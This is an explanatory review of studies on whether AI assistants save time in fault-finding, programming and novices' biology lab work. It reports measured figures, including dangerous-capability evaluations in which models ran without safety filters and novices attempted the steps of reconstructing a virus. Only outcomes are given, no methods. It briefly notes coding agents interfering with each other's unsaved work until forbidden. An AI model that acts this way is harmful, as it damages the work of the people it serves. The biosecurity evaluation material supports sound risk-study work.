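Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, studied other tasks, including deciding whether an alert about a possible data leak was genuine, for example whether an employee had really tried to copy a confidential file. Copilot users took 18.38% less time to decide, or up to about 30% less under different assumptions, but only for genuine leaks that people classified by hand. There was no clear saving for false alarms, perhaps because someone who has recognised one can quickly dismiss others like it.

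The saving was much larger, 54.34%, for resolving conflicts between device policies, such as two rules that require different kinds of password. Copilot can list the devices and settings in conflict, which administrators would otherwise have to check one at a time. This case is unusually favourable because the records contain everything needed to identify the fault.

Faster fixes are less useful if they do not last. Bono and colleagues found that adopters were 68% less likely to have to reopen an incident, but this result is uncertain. The estimate fell to 19% when they included organisations with extremely high reopening rates, and none of their alternative calculations ruled out chance.

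Neither study assigned Copilot at random. Companies that bought it may have had bigger security budgets that also paid for more analysts, and the companies with the most to gain were probably the most likely to buy it. Both papers acknowledge this. Microsoft also tested its own product in all three studies, which is a reason to want independent results. But the studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so a current assistant might save more time.

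Evidence from outside Microsoft also suggests that assistants save time, but it is weaker. In a 2023 working paper, which Bono and Xu summarise, the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 14%. This means about 12% less time per issue (1 − 1/1.14).

In the earlier example of the 100-week project, a 30% saving on the 15 weeks of diagnostic reasoning would be 4.5 weeks, compared with 7.5 weeks if the speed doubled. But none of Microsoft's studies measured how often people escalated a problem or how long they then waited, so they do not test the argument that assistants save time mainly by reducing the time people spend waiting for experts.

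### Accelerators and factories

Hellert and colleagues report a much larger saving on a scientific machine, the Advanced Light Source. They write that their agent shortened the preparation of the magnet experiment described earlier by "two orders of magnitude", or roughly a factor of 100. They compared this with the time that writing and debugging the scripts by hand would typically take, and do not report timing an expert on the same task.

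Even if their estimate is right, the whole experiment sped up much less than the preparation did. If preparation time fell from five hours to three minutes and the measurement still took an hour, the total fell from six hours to 63 minutes, so the experiment was less than six times faster.

Hellert and colleagues expect the same abilities to help when something breaks, though their experiment did not involve a fault. Any interruption of the beam means losing at least half an hour and can disrupt dozens of experiments. The agent can set up a live chart of, say, the beam current and a cavity's temperature from a one-line request, so the operator doesn't have to search for the channels. The paper gives no figures for how much sooner operators got the beam back.

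Bosch is installing a system called CausalPulse at a South Carolina plant that makes oxygen sensors. Robots grind each sensor in a series of steps. The plant scraps about 4% of its output, which costs roughly $15 million a year. When a measurement falls outside its limits, CausalPulse ranks the earlier settings that could have caused the problem, such as the depth or angle of a grind. A language model plans the analysis, and statistical software does the ranking.

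*CausalPulse* (Shyalika, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 98.73% on the plant's data. This rate measures how often the software carried out its workflow as intended, for example by choosing the right tools in the right order, not how often it diagnosed faults correctly. When the researchers checked the diagnoses, the system had ranked a true cause first for 44% of anomalies, in the top two for 65%, and in the top three for 73%, with no improvement from including lower-ranked causes.

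How much time such a list saves depends on how long each suggestion takes to test. For example, an engineer might need 4 hours to find the cause on her own. If she first tests the top three suggestions in order, stopping when one proves right, she makes 1.91 tests on average (0.44 × 1 + 0.21 × 2 + 0.35 × 3). All three fail 27% of the time, and she then needs the full 4 hours, which adds an average of 1.08 hours. In total, she needs about 2 hours on average if each test takes half an hour, but 4.9 hours if each takes two hours, which is longer than searching without the list. The list saves her time only if each test takes less than about an hour and a half.

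Shyalika and colleagues report that CausalPulse completes an analysis in under a minute, but they do not measure how long staff take to find a fault with or without it.

An aerospace factory owned by RTX is at an earlier stage. In *Large Language Model Accelerated Maintenance Insights*, Getz and Tong gave a small language model six years of maintenance records for a machine tool. Their software first replaced the technicians' abbreviations and jargon with plain terms. The model then extracted each problem and its solution, and other software sorted the results into eight groups. The group that caused the most downtime was pressure problems from a faulty pump. Technicians could use these groups to look up past fixes, but Getz and Tong leave an assistant that answers questions to future work, and they do not measure any time saved.

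### The work of explaining the problem

Microsoft's results may not carry over to other engineering work, because Copilot already had access to the relevant records, while engineers often have to supply the context themselves. For *Controlling Context* (2025), Moss, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 17 hardware and software engineers at a large chip company who used AI tools heavily.

Eleven of the engineers described trouble with documents, such as the tool answering from the neighbouring cell of a table, or from a footnote instead of the main text. Nine complained that answers gave general steps for solving a problem when they had wanted the solution. Some also reported trouble with the company's own terms or with simple conversions between number formats.

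Wrong answers from the AI bothered the chip engineers less than the researchers had expected. Testing and verification already take up more than half the effort of developing a chip, and the engineers relied on these checks to catch the AI's mistakes as well as people's, but a maintenance technician working alone at night has no such checks.

To get useful answers, the engineers split problems into small pieces, reworded their questions and spelled out the context. One engineer found that the tool handled 10 or 20 lines of code well but could go wrong when given a hundred. Moss and colleagues argue that any claim about productivity should account for this effort. In the earlier control cabinet example, an extra hour spent explaining the problem would reduce the saving from 2.5 hours to 1.5.

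The interviews do not show how much time this effort usually takes. They also leave out engineers who tried the tools and gave up, and who might have had worse trouble. Newer models probably read tables better than the models these engineers used, but someone still has to give them a company's private terms.

### Tests without a person doing the repair

Some tests measure only the quality of the advice. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 991 questions from Reddit about phones, computers and lost data. Technicians with more than ten years' experience wrote the reference answers. GPT-5.4 did best, with an overall score of 0.84 out of 1 on data-recovery questions in English. A related model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the answers and may have favoured those similar to its own.

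The models were most useful for problems with clear procedures, such as encrypted drives or faulty cables, and for faults that people can find by looking or with simple electrical measurements. They were worst at phone repairs, especially damaged circuit boards. They also did poorly on Face ID faults, perhaps because diagnosing these requires tools and documentation that Apple controls.

Some of the bad advice could make things worse. To recover lost data, GPT-5.4 sometimes suggested running repair software on a failing drive before copying its contents. On phone repairs, three of the six models scored below 0.25 out of 1 for safety. Rahman and colleagues found that one of these, Claude 4.6, gave too few warnings about hazards such as batteries and liquid damage.

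Even correct advice was sometimes badly organised. GPT-5.4 often answered computer questions with a long checklist that did not put the most likely next step first. As in the pump example, a complete list in a poor order can waste much of the time it should save. Each model had to answer a single message, with no report of what happened when the user tried the first step, so the models might have done better in a conversation.

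*Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (Damarla and Zhu, 2026) tested methods on multiple-choice questions about which sensor reading would reveal a given fault in pumps, turbines and other industrial machines. A small language model answered 55% correctly, while a search method that compared each option with earlier questions, without a language model, scored 73%.

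After training on similar questions, the language model scored 88%. When Damarla and Zhu changed the questions, for example by rewording them and shuffling the options, its score fell to 41–43%. Technicians describe the same fault in many ways, so the 88% probably overstates how well the model would do in a factory. The largest current models may handle rewording better than this small one did.

### A pilot on software faults

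In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Biolo, Tezza and colleagues timed eight doctoral students as they tried to find and repair security flaws in computer programs. Each student worked on four flaws, two with an assistant and two without. The students first had to work out what was wrong, unlike developers in most trials of programming assistants, who write new code.

The students took 13.82 minutes on average with the assistant and 15.59 without, a saving of 11%. They produced a secure repair in 8 of 16 attempts with the assistant and 7 of 16 without. The researchers ran hidden security tests on the finished programs to catch superficial fixes. Two repairs made without the assistant passed the visible functional tests but failed the security tests, while none of the assisted repairs did.

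With so few attempts, these differences are far too small to support any conclusion. The 20-minute limit also makes the times hard to interpret, because 7 attempts with the assistant ran out of time, compared with 5 without it. If every unfinished attempt had needed another 14 minutes, the two averages would have been equal. The students used GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model. The researchers plan a larger study with 60 freelance developers, a 30-minute limit and a choice of models.

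### Why before-and-after figures are not enough

The coin-toss trial suggested earlier for the pump would suit other maintenance work. Researchers would record how long the machine stood idle, whether the technician had to call an expert, and whether the fault came back within a few weeks. None of the studies of accelerators or factories described above did this.

It is much easier for a vendor to compare repair times before and after a customer started using its product. But the average repair time can fall even if no repair gets faster. Suppose hard faults at a plant take 10 hours to repair and easy ones take 2, with or without the assistant. If 60% of recorded faults are hard, the average is 6.8 hours. If the assistant makes it easier to log small problems, so that hard faults fall to 40% of the records, the average drops to 5.2 hours, and the vendor could report a saving of almost a quarter.

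A simple before-and-after comparison can also overstate the time an assistant saves. A plant is most likely to buy an assistant after a run of bad breakdowns, and the next few months would probably have been better anyway. It may also train its staff or replace old parts at the same time. Microsoft's studies of live operations dealt with some of these problems by comparing adopters with other organisations or allowing for trends over time. Vendors can also choose which customers to write about. If Copilot's slow start is typical, a result from the third month will look much better than one from the first.

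Users' own estimates of the time saved can also be wrong. In the trial with IT administrators, Copilot saved just under 19 minutes on average, but 64.5% of its users thought it had saved them more than 20 minutes, and 41.9% thought more than 30.

### Beginners, experts and kinds of fault

Beginners seem to gain more than experts in office work. In the study of customer-support agents, novices resolved 34% more issues per hour with the assistant, while the most skilled agents barely improved. That is about 25% less time per issue, although the two studies of live operations list it as a 34% reduction. In an earlier Microsoft trial on investigating security incidents, which Bono and Xu also cite, the quality of the work rose by 35% for novices and 7% for professionals.

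Bono and Xu's own results are less clear. On sign-in problems, Copilot raised accuracy by 57% among people with less than three years' experience and by 43% among those with at least three years. On device tasks, it saved the more experienced group 30% of their time and the less experienced group 13%. These differences between the groups could be due to chance.

A beginner can carry out nearly any computer check that the assistant suggests, because most involve opening a page or reading a record. Physical repairs are harder for beginners. Someone who has never opened a phone may damage the battery while following correct instructions, and is less likely than an expert to notice when the instructions are wrong. Experts might therefore gain more than beginners from advice on difficult physical faults, though the studies above did not test this.

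The kind of fault probably matters at least as much as experience. The largest measured savings came where the software could read the evidence directly, as with conflicting policies and failed sign-ins. By the same reasoning, an assistant connected to the pump's records could save an engineer a good deal of time if the motor current points to the cause. If she can only distinguish a worn bearing from a blocked impeller by opening the pump, the assistant can suggest which to check first, but she still has to open the pump and check.

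## Whether faster tasks become shorter projects and smaller teams

Software is the best place to see whether time saved on single tasks shortens whole projects, because programmers' tools record each stage of the work. Most of the research covers programming in general, not just fault-finding. The newer studies mainly concern agents that write code rather than assistants that answer questions.

### Two trials with experienced programmers

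In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI tools helped programmers who already knew their projects well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 participants had worked for five years on average on their large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They listed 246 real tasks, such as faults to fix and features to add, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one.

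Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. Economists had forecast a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

The setting was probably hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models. Becker and colleagues write that their result does not show that AI is useless in other settings, or that later models would not help in this one.

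METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the 10 programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so either saving could be due to chance.

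The real saving is probably larger, because programmers kept some of the best cases for AI out of the experiment. Some refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers METR surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. AI reduces the total from 20 hours to 14.6, a saving of 27%. If she submits only the first six, the experiment measures a saving of 5%.

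This explanation assumes that programmers know which tasks AI will speed up, but in the first trial they were badly wrong about its overall effect. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) found that AI cut task time by about 12% where the programmer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by about 5% elsewhere. Programmers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, though not a very good one. TFD estimated a saving of 6% for the whole sample. The estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half the tasks and programmers were missing and that these resembled the best cases in the data, assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large saving.

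METR also had trouble measuring time. Some programmers set an agent to work on one task and did something unrelated while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long the task had taken. A programmer who works like this may get more done in a week even if no single task finishes sooner, which is a reason to measure output as well as time.

### More changes per programmer

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests completed per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review before they join the main code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed the company's 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

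The company reached its target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three months of activity, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably did not cause all of this increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after their first use of AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

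Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two methods that compare new users only with people who had not yet started estimate average gains of about 14% and 18%, but either result could be due to chance. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that builds up over time. In their data, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months, so a short experiment would miss most of the effect.

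Developers may have needed months to learn how to use the tools, or the tools may have improved. He and his colleagues could not separate the two, because new models came out while everyone was using AI more. In a study of early Claude Code users, described below, output rose sharply when a better model arrived, which suggests that the models mattered more than practice.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so engineers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet a target for pull requests. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

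Bug fixes grew especially fast. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. AI may have helped them clear a backlog of old faults, or they may have had to repair new faults in code that AI had written. He and colleagues did not have the records to tell these apart. Clearing old faults would shorten projects, while repairing new ones would use up part of the time saved in writing the code.

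With AI, output rose by 44% in repositories (the stores that hold a project's code) that the company had created since 2022. It rose by 12% in older ones, which could be due to chance. METR's first trial also involved mature projects. If the code's age explains the difference, plants that run on decades-old control software would probably gain less than a new software company.

He et al. regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI, and monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

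### From code to released software

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing code and working on it together. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similar programmer from exactly a year earlier, because many programmers in the same year might have been using AI without any public sign of it.

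The table shows how much programmers' output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after they adopted a tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. The agents in the last column, such as Claude Code, write and edit code alongside the programmer. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software. The middle column comes from a formula explained below.

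| Stage | Autocomplete | Formula's prediction for autocomplete | Agents working alongside a programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (starting point) | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

When Demirer and colleagues include a third kind of tool, agents that carry out a task alone, they estimate a total increase of 180% in commits but only 30% in releases. The comparison is slightly unfair because these agents add commits but cannot publish releases. Without them, commits rose by about 145%, still almost five times the rise in releases.

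To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with new human effort. In the standard form of such a model, with the values they estimate from the autocomplete results, the formula is:

output of a stage = (0.75 × *x*^−3 + 0.25 × *h*^−3)^(−1/3)

Here *x* is the amount of work arriving and *h* is the human effort at that stage, both relative to their levels before AI. The power of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. When autocomplete raises the amount of code to 3.28 times its old level and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces 1.54 times as much as before. Using 1.54 as the new *x* gives the output of the stage after that, and so on down the table.

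This formula, like Amdahl's, has an upper limit. With an unlimited supply of code and no extra human effort, the next stage would produce only 59% more, and releases would rise by about 9%. Agents raised releases by more than that, 20%, probably because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, but they expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of those stages.

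The number of releases is an imperfect measure of finished work. A team that publishes a new version every month will show no increase even if each version contains twice as much. Releases also rose gradually after people adopted agents, so some of the effect may have come after the 30 weeks the study covered. But the averages may overstate what busy professionals gain. The least active quarter of programmers made 217% more commits with agents working alongside them, while the most active quarter made 62% more.

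The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined.

*Who Is Using AI to Code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), another large study, found a much smaller effect on output. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of the functions (small self-contained pieces of code) in American programs written in Python, and that it had increased programmers' quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. The difference may be partly because the 3.6% average includes people who made little use of AI, whereas Demirer and colleagues measured the change among those who adopted it.

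### Work waiting for review

At the company that He and colleagues studied, work piled up at code review. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The company coped by leaving much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also checked less thoroughly, commenting on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%.

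He and his colleagues found no sign that quality suffered. For example, developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. But these crude measures would miss a fault nobody had yet noticed, or code that will be hard to maintain in a few years.

Some open-source projects seem to have skipped review instead. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Where people do check the code, much of the work may fall on the most experienced, whose time assistants are supposed to free. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) found that output rose in open-source projects after GitHub introduced its Copilot assistant. He and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the extra code leaves maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

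A backlog can slow each piece of work even while the team gets more done. Pull requests written by AI took about 22% longer from first commit to completion than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Suppose a team used to finish 20 changes a month, each taking 5 days. With AI it finishes 40 a month, but each takes 6 days. A project of 200 independent changes now takes 5 months instead of 10, but a project of 20 changes that each have to wait for the one before takes 120 days instead of 100.

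Fault-finding is often like the second project, because a team may discover the next fault only after it has fixed the last one. Monthly output figures don't measure how long such a project takes, so a company would have to record when each project started and when it first produced a working result.

### One person with AI against a pair

The evidence on team size includes *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on a randomised experiment at Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods. In the experiment, 791 of the company's professionals each spent a day in 2024 developing ideas for new products, packaging or marketing. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one researcher and one commercial specialist, and about half of each group had an assistant based on GPT-4. Evaluators scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from.

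Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, people working alone with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. (A standard deviation measures how widely the scores varied.) One person with AI did at least as well as two without it, and adding a second person barely improved the score when AI was available.

The assistant also seems to have supplied some of the missing partner's expertise. Researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones when they worked without AI, but both groups produced more balanced proposals with it. This result is the best support so far for the idea that one engineer with an assistant could cover a field that now requires a part-time specialist.

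But the experiment ended with a written proposal. Nobody had to build a prototype, find out why it failed, or get a factory to make the product, and a second person may help more at those stages. The pairs were also randomly assigned and worked remotely, so they may have done worse than an established team. Proposals written with AI were much longer, which might have impressed the evaluators.

### A port in eleven days

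One software project suggests how far an agent can reduce both time and staff. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which makes certain memory faults less likely. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that this would have taken a small team a year. He did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

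Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code. He tried the process on 3 files before starting on all 1,448. In the main stage, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for reasons it would fail, and another made the corrections.

None of the new code worked at first, so much of the remaining work was troubleshooting. The agents fixed the errors that stopped the code from compiling, got the main commands to run, and then worked through the failing tests. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output. When he saw a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, about two minutes into the first full run, the agents began interfering with each other's unsaved work, so he had to forbid the commands that caused it.

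According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), the AI cost an estimated $165,000, which Sumner did not have to pay because he works at Anthropic. If "a small team" means three engineers, the agents replaced roughly three years of work, and $165,000 is a low price for that. A company that only wanted to save a few weeks might not think it worth paying.

Finishing the project took longer than 11 days. Work on the code began on 4 May, and the first real use came about six weeks later, still much less than a year, when Anthropic's own Claude Code started using the new version on 17 June. On 19 July, Willison found that the latest stable public release of Bun was still the one from 12 May, although people could install a preview of the new version.

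This case was unusually well suited to agents. They had to reproduce an existing program, so nobody had to decide what it should do. Bun also had a set of tests with a million checks, which worked in either language and quickly showed whether a repair had succeeded. An engineer with a faulty pump has no comparable set of tests. Sumner had written the original version, so he knew what to look for in the output.

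There are also reasons to be cautious about the account itself. Sumner works for the company that makes the model, and he compares the 11 days with his own estimate of a year. People are also more likely to write about a port that worked than about one they abandoned after two weeks.

Agents need more help on ordinary work. In September 2026, Help Net Security reported figures from OpenAI showing that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. The figures exclude failed tasks, so the agents completed fewer than half of all attempted tasks of this length without help.

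The number of agents one engineer can supervise depends on how long each intervention takes. Suppose a task takes an agent six hours and half the tasks need one intervention. If each intervention takes 20 minutes, the average task needs 10 minutes of the engineer's time, and she could in principle supervise 36 agents at once. If each takes two hours, she could supervise six. She would also need time to check the finished work, which would reduce both numbers.

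### The number of people on each project

None of these studies counted how many people worked on each project before and after a company adopted AI. The nearest figures come from He and colleagues, who studied a company where total pull requests tripled while pull requests per active developer doubled. This implies that the number of active developers rose by about half.

The company's teams could still have become smaller. Its repositories increased from about 500 to over 1,000 between 2024 and 2026, which could mean fewer people worked on each. But a repository is not the same as a project, and only 364 were active during the study.

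Some management advice goes further than this evidence. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an MIT Sloan article based on the research by Demirer and colleagues, calls smaller teams "an obvious first step". It suggests that a company could retrain some workers for the stages where work is held up, or keep all its developers, hire new people for those stages and form more teams. Retraining would leave the total number of staff much the same, and hiring would increase it. The research measured output per programmer and did not test whether smaller teams did as well as larger ones.

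The evidence also comes almost entirely from software, apart from the one-day workshop at Procter & Gamble, so it does not show what happens when a team has to build and repair machines. In that work, the gains would probably shrink even more between the first stage and the last, because more of the later stages are physical. An engineering company could check this by using its timesheets and delivery records to compare the team size and duration of similar projects from before and after it introduced an assistant.

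## Whether advice on a screen becomes success in novices' hands

The programmers and administrators in the studies above could already do the work their assistants advised them on, but much of the concern about dangerous programmes is that AI will let novices do work that used to require experts. Most studies that test this are in biology. Some ask a model questions without a novice involved, others give novices a model to use while they work at a computer, and a few have novices use one in a laboratory. Models answer the questions very well, but the largest laboratory trial so far found no clear increase in the number of novices who completed the work.

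### Models answering on their own

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares models with experts on open-ended questions about common problems in experiments. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on chemistry. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model the institute tested did. The best scored almost 90% higher than the experts, or about 84% (0.44 × 1.9).

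The institute also tested models' advice based on photographs. The questions resemble those a novice might ask when she gets stuck following written instructions, for example because she can't interpret an instrument reading or suspects contamination. On three sets of these questions, experts scored 42%, 48% and 64%. Models used to give much worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory, but they first beat the experts in mid-2025. This weakens Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's prediction that machines would struggle to judge from an experiment's appearance whether it is going well.

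One of the researchers behind the laboratory trial described below, writing for METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

These scores probably overstate how much a novice would gain. Whoever wrote each question had already noticed that something was wrong and chosen which details to mention, and novices may do neither well. Language models graded the answers to AISI's troubleshooting questions, and the institute says it is still working on how to check such grading.

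High scores also make the tests less useful for tracking progress. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology tests no longer provide useful information about what models can do. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which are thought to matter most for real risks.

### Novices working at a computer

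The first studies of people using models found little benefit. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a 2024 experiment with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned people in each group to use the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, then asked them about the stages of creating a biological threat. Accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but both differences could be due to chance.

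RAND's *Red-Teaming the Risks of Using AI in Biological Attacks* reports a similar result from small teams who spent seven weeks planning an imaginary attack. Experts judged most plans unworkable or close to it, and teams with a language model did not score significantly higher than teams with only the internet. The best plan came from a team of language-model specialists, but they took its content from published papers, not the AI.

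More recent models have produced much larger gains. AISI asked non-experts to write instructions for an advanced virology procedure, and those with leading models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible set than those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the effect on the success rate depends on how many people succeed with only the internet. For example, 4.7 times the odds would raise a success rate of 10% to 34%, and a rate of 50% to 82%.

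Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer. They had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds. The share of correct answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times as many.

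In the study, ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. The results for written tasks therefore come from many answers by only a few people. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each.

Novices with AI beat human experts on three of the four sets of tasks where Zhang and colleagues could compare them. In a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices without AI. But the experts might have done better with more time, as they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

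The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, a model working alone scored 49%, novices with AI scored 25%, and experts scored 33%. Novices often failed to get the good answers the model could give, or did not recognise them. Those who accepted more of the models' suggestions tended to score higher. On a set of very hard general questions, however, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

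Novices also had difficulty knowing when they were right. Those with AI who said they were completely confident were correct only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for equally confident novices without AI. Someone choosing which of several suggestions to try in a laboratory would have the same difficulty, and each wrong choice could waste days.

AI made no clear difference on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues gave every novice the scientific paper describing the method, and suspect that this removed most of what AI would have contributed. Refusals by some models and a missing part of the instructions also affected this task. If Zhang and colleagues are right about the paper, AI may add less for a team that already knows which papers to read.

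### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Unlike these tests, a randomised trial run by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, required participants to carry out experiments. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied biological subjects.

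From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. Participants had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could not ask anyone for help. They could repeat each task as often as they liked.

Seventy-seven people were randomly assigned to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

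The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. These represent the main laboratory work of reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence, though participants did them separately and some were simplified. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This surprised most people who had tried to predict the outcome. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The table shows the median predictions and the success rates that Hong and colleagues had assumed when they planned the trial.

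| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Trial planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Prediction of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest from the actual result. They may have underestimated how much of their skill a beginner lacks.

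AI seems to have helped more with the separate tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But this comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out, and AI may have affected who stayed.

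People with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. This average counts people who never succeeded as having taken the whole trial, so the six-day difference partly reflects the larger number of people with AI who succeeded. Hong and colleagues found no clear difference in speed for the other tasks.

Improving the success rate on one task only slightly raises the share of people who complete a chain of tasks, as the O-ring model predicts. Raising success at growing cells from 55.3% to 68.8% multiplies it by 1.24. If the other tasks had stayed as hard as before, the share completing all three would have risen by the same factor, from 6.6% to about 8%, or roughly one more person in the group.

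To look for smaller effects, Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of them, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA. A statistical model combining all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to treat the result as tentative until it is tested again.

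### What so few successes can rule out

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so chance could easily have hidden a useful effect. On the main measure, the interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, the true rate with it could be between about 2% and 17%.

Novices with AI succeeded less often in the trial than forecasters expected. If 27% of novices could complete the core tasks with these models, four or fewer in a group of 77 would succeed only about once in a million trials. But the forecasters also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25 (27/12), and the trial doesn't rule that out, because 2.25 lies inside the interval.

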